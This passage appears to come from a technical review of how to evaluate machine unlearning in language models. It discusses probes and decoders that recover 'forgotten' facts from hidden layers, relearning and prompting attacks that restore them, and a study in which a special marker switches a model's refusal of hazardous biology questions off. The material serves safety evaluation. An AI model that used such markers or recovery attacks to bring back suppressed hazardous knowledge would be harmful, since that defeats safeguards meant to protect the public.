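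The left side measures how much the output $Z$ reveals about the sensitive content $S$, given the preceding text $C$. On the right, $\mu_S$ is the average position of the activations along that direction for each value of $S$, and $\varepsilon$ measures how unevenly the word scores change when the activations move along that direction. A newly trained decoder can have a larger $\varepsilon$ and so recover information that the model's own decoder does not reveal.

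The researchers tested unlearning on invented authors, news articles and WMDP-Bio questions rewritten without answer options. Nearly all the methods leaked more from the hidden layers than from the output. On WMDP-Bio, a language model acting as judge found almost no harmful content in the output of three methods, but the new decoders still recovered a substantial amount. RMU had the best multiple-choice score (31.2%, against 41.6% and 42.5% for two other methods, where lower is better), but it leaked considerably more than those two in written answers.

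One news question is what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models gave wrong years, but decoders at layer 28 produced the correct one, 2005. The decoders may have recovered a memory of the article, but a model never trained on the article could probably infer the year, because newspapers widely reported the couple's civil partnership in December 2005.

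A model that never saw the data would help to settle this, but the study reports none. Its "original" models for the invented authors and the news had seen all the data, including the material to be forgotten. For the invented authors, this control would have taken little compute, because the model learned about them only in fine-tuning. The researchers could have fine-tuned another copy without those authors and trained decoders on it in the same way.

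The decoders can also learn a lot from their own training. In Llama 2 7B, the model used for the news articles, a decoder has about 131 million adjustable weights. The set of invented authors has 400 questions about 20 people, so an 80% training share would typically contain about 16 questions on each person. Some of the apparent leakage may come from those questions, and the study has no control task for calculating selectivity.

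The relearning results suggest that at least some of the leakage is real. The researchers added a term to an existing unlearning method, NPO, that trains the model to make such decoders fail. After 75 steps of further training on forgotten news text, the NPO model scored 41.5 for reproducing the articles, while the version with the added term scored 26.8. Making the information harder for decoders to read also slowed its return. But another method's score rose from 13.9 to 78.9, above the original model's 56.3, so the further training must also have taught the models something new.

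### The direction of a forgotten subject

In November, Peleg and colleagues applied their comparison of named and anonymised questions to unlearned models. They divided the questions about a subject into ten groups, found the average direction of the activation differences in each group, and measured how much the ten directions disagreed:

$$D = 2 - 2\bar{c}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine between pairs of directions. $D$ is 0 if all ten directions are the same and 2 if they are perpendicular to each other. Before unlearning, the average gap between Harry Potter and the invented authors was 1.2.

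They then used five unlearning methods to try to make three models forget Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text worse, reduced the overlap between Llama 3 8B's answers and the correct ones to zero but barely changed $D$. RMU changed the internal pattern more, as expected from a method that acts directly on activations, but didn't erase it.

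The attacks gave mixed evidence on whether consistent directions mean retained knowledge. If they do, models with more scattered directions should be harder to attack. When the attack put examples in the prompt, the rank correlation between $D$ and recovery was −0.51, as predicted. But the average effect of this attack was close to zero for every method, so the correlation mostly reflects small differences. For two other attacks, a related measure of scatter correlated positively with recovery, at 0.45 and 0.48. Peleg and colleagues suggest that a scattered representation gives these attacks more directions to exploit, but they haven't tested this explanation.

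A low $D$ after unlearning is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how many facts remain. Domain recognition could also explain a low $D$, and we can't rule that out without comparing against a model that never saw the subject. If questions about the removed domain still produced consistent directions in a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, the measure would be detecting something other than the removed facts.

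### Keeping the knowledge behind a marker

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (July 2026) deliberately kept hazardous knowledge in the model. They put a special marker before hazardous sentences during continued pretraining, then trained the model to answer hazardous questions after the marker and refuse them without it. One 14-billion-parameter model scored 80.4% on WMDP-Bio with the marker and 10.1% without it, mostly because it refused to answer. The logit lens showed that adding the marker lowered the scores of refusal words such as "Sorry" near the end of the network and raised those of subject words such as "virus". When they skipped the marking in pretraining, the marker still weakened refusal but no longer raised the score of "virus". The logit lens therefore detected a change in topic as well as refusal, but the accuracy with the marker is much better evidence that the model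 kept the facts.

### A retrained model as the standard

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only when the goal is to match a model retrained without the unwanted data. If $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ is the retrained one, the requirement is

$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \leq \tau$$

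Training involves chance, so $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the probability distribution over the models that a procedure can produce. The distance between the two distributions, which researchers can measure in the weights or in behaviour, must not exceed a tolerance $\tau$.

Under this standard, the target is the retrained model's behavior, not the lowest possible score. A retrained model may still answer correctly because the same information appears elsewhere in its data, or answer partly correctly from context. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every question can score zero and still differ greatly from the retrained one. Circuit breaking has this problem in the open-book test, where a retrained model would use the passage.

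Their argument is mainly about outputs, but it applies to probes as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe scores 84% on an unfiltered model, 75% on its unlearned version and 66% on a matched filtered model, where guessing gives 50%. Compared with guessing, the unlearned model has kept 25 of the original 34 points, or 74%. But the filtered model gets 16 of those points without the removed documents. The share of the documents' own contribution that remains is

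$$\frac{75 - 66}{84 - 66} = 50\%$$

If the unlearned model scored 60%, below the filtered one, unlearning would probably have damaged related knowledge too. Without a filtered model for comparison, researchers can't distinguish these cases and could easily mistake ordinary inference for a failure to forget.

The *Deep Ignorance* suite nearly provides the required reference. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using it to test unlearning methods. A researcher could fit new decoders to the unfiltered model, the same model with circuit breaking, and a filtered model. If the decoders worked equally well on the first two and much worse on the filtered model, circuit breaking would have hidden the knowledge without removing it. However, the definition compares ranges of possible models, and the suite has only one unfiltered run.

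Most large models have no such reference, and retraining one would cost too much. Yoon and colleagues accept this and recommend the best available substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the unwanted data. They object only when researchers skip the comparison and still claim to have removed the data's influence.

An unlearned model isn't necessarily safe just because it matches one retrained without the hazardous data, since the retrained model may itself infer a hazardous fact from the neighbouring science. Yoon and colleagues treat preventing a model from giving such inferred answers as a separate policy goal, and note that WMDP measures reduced capability, not the removal of particular data. A filtered model is the right baseline for judging what unlearning has left behind, but its score on a probe may still be well above zero.
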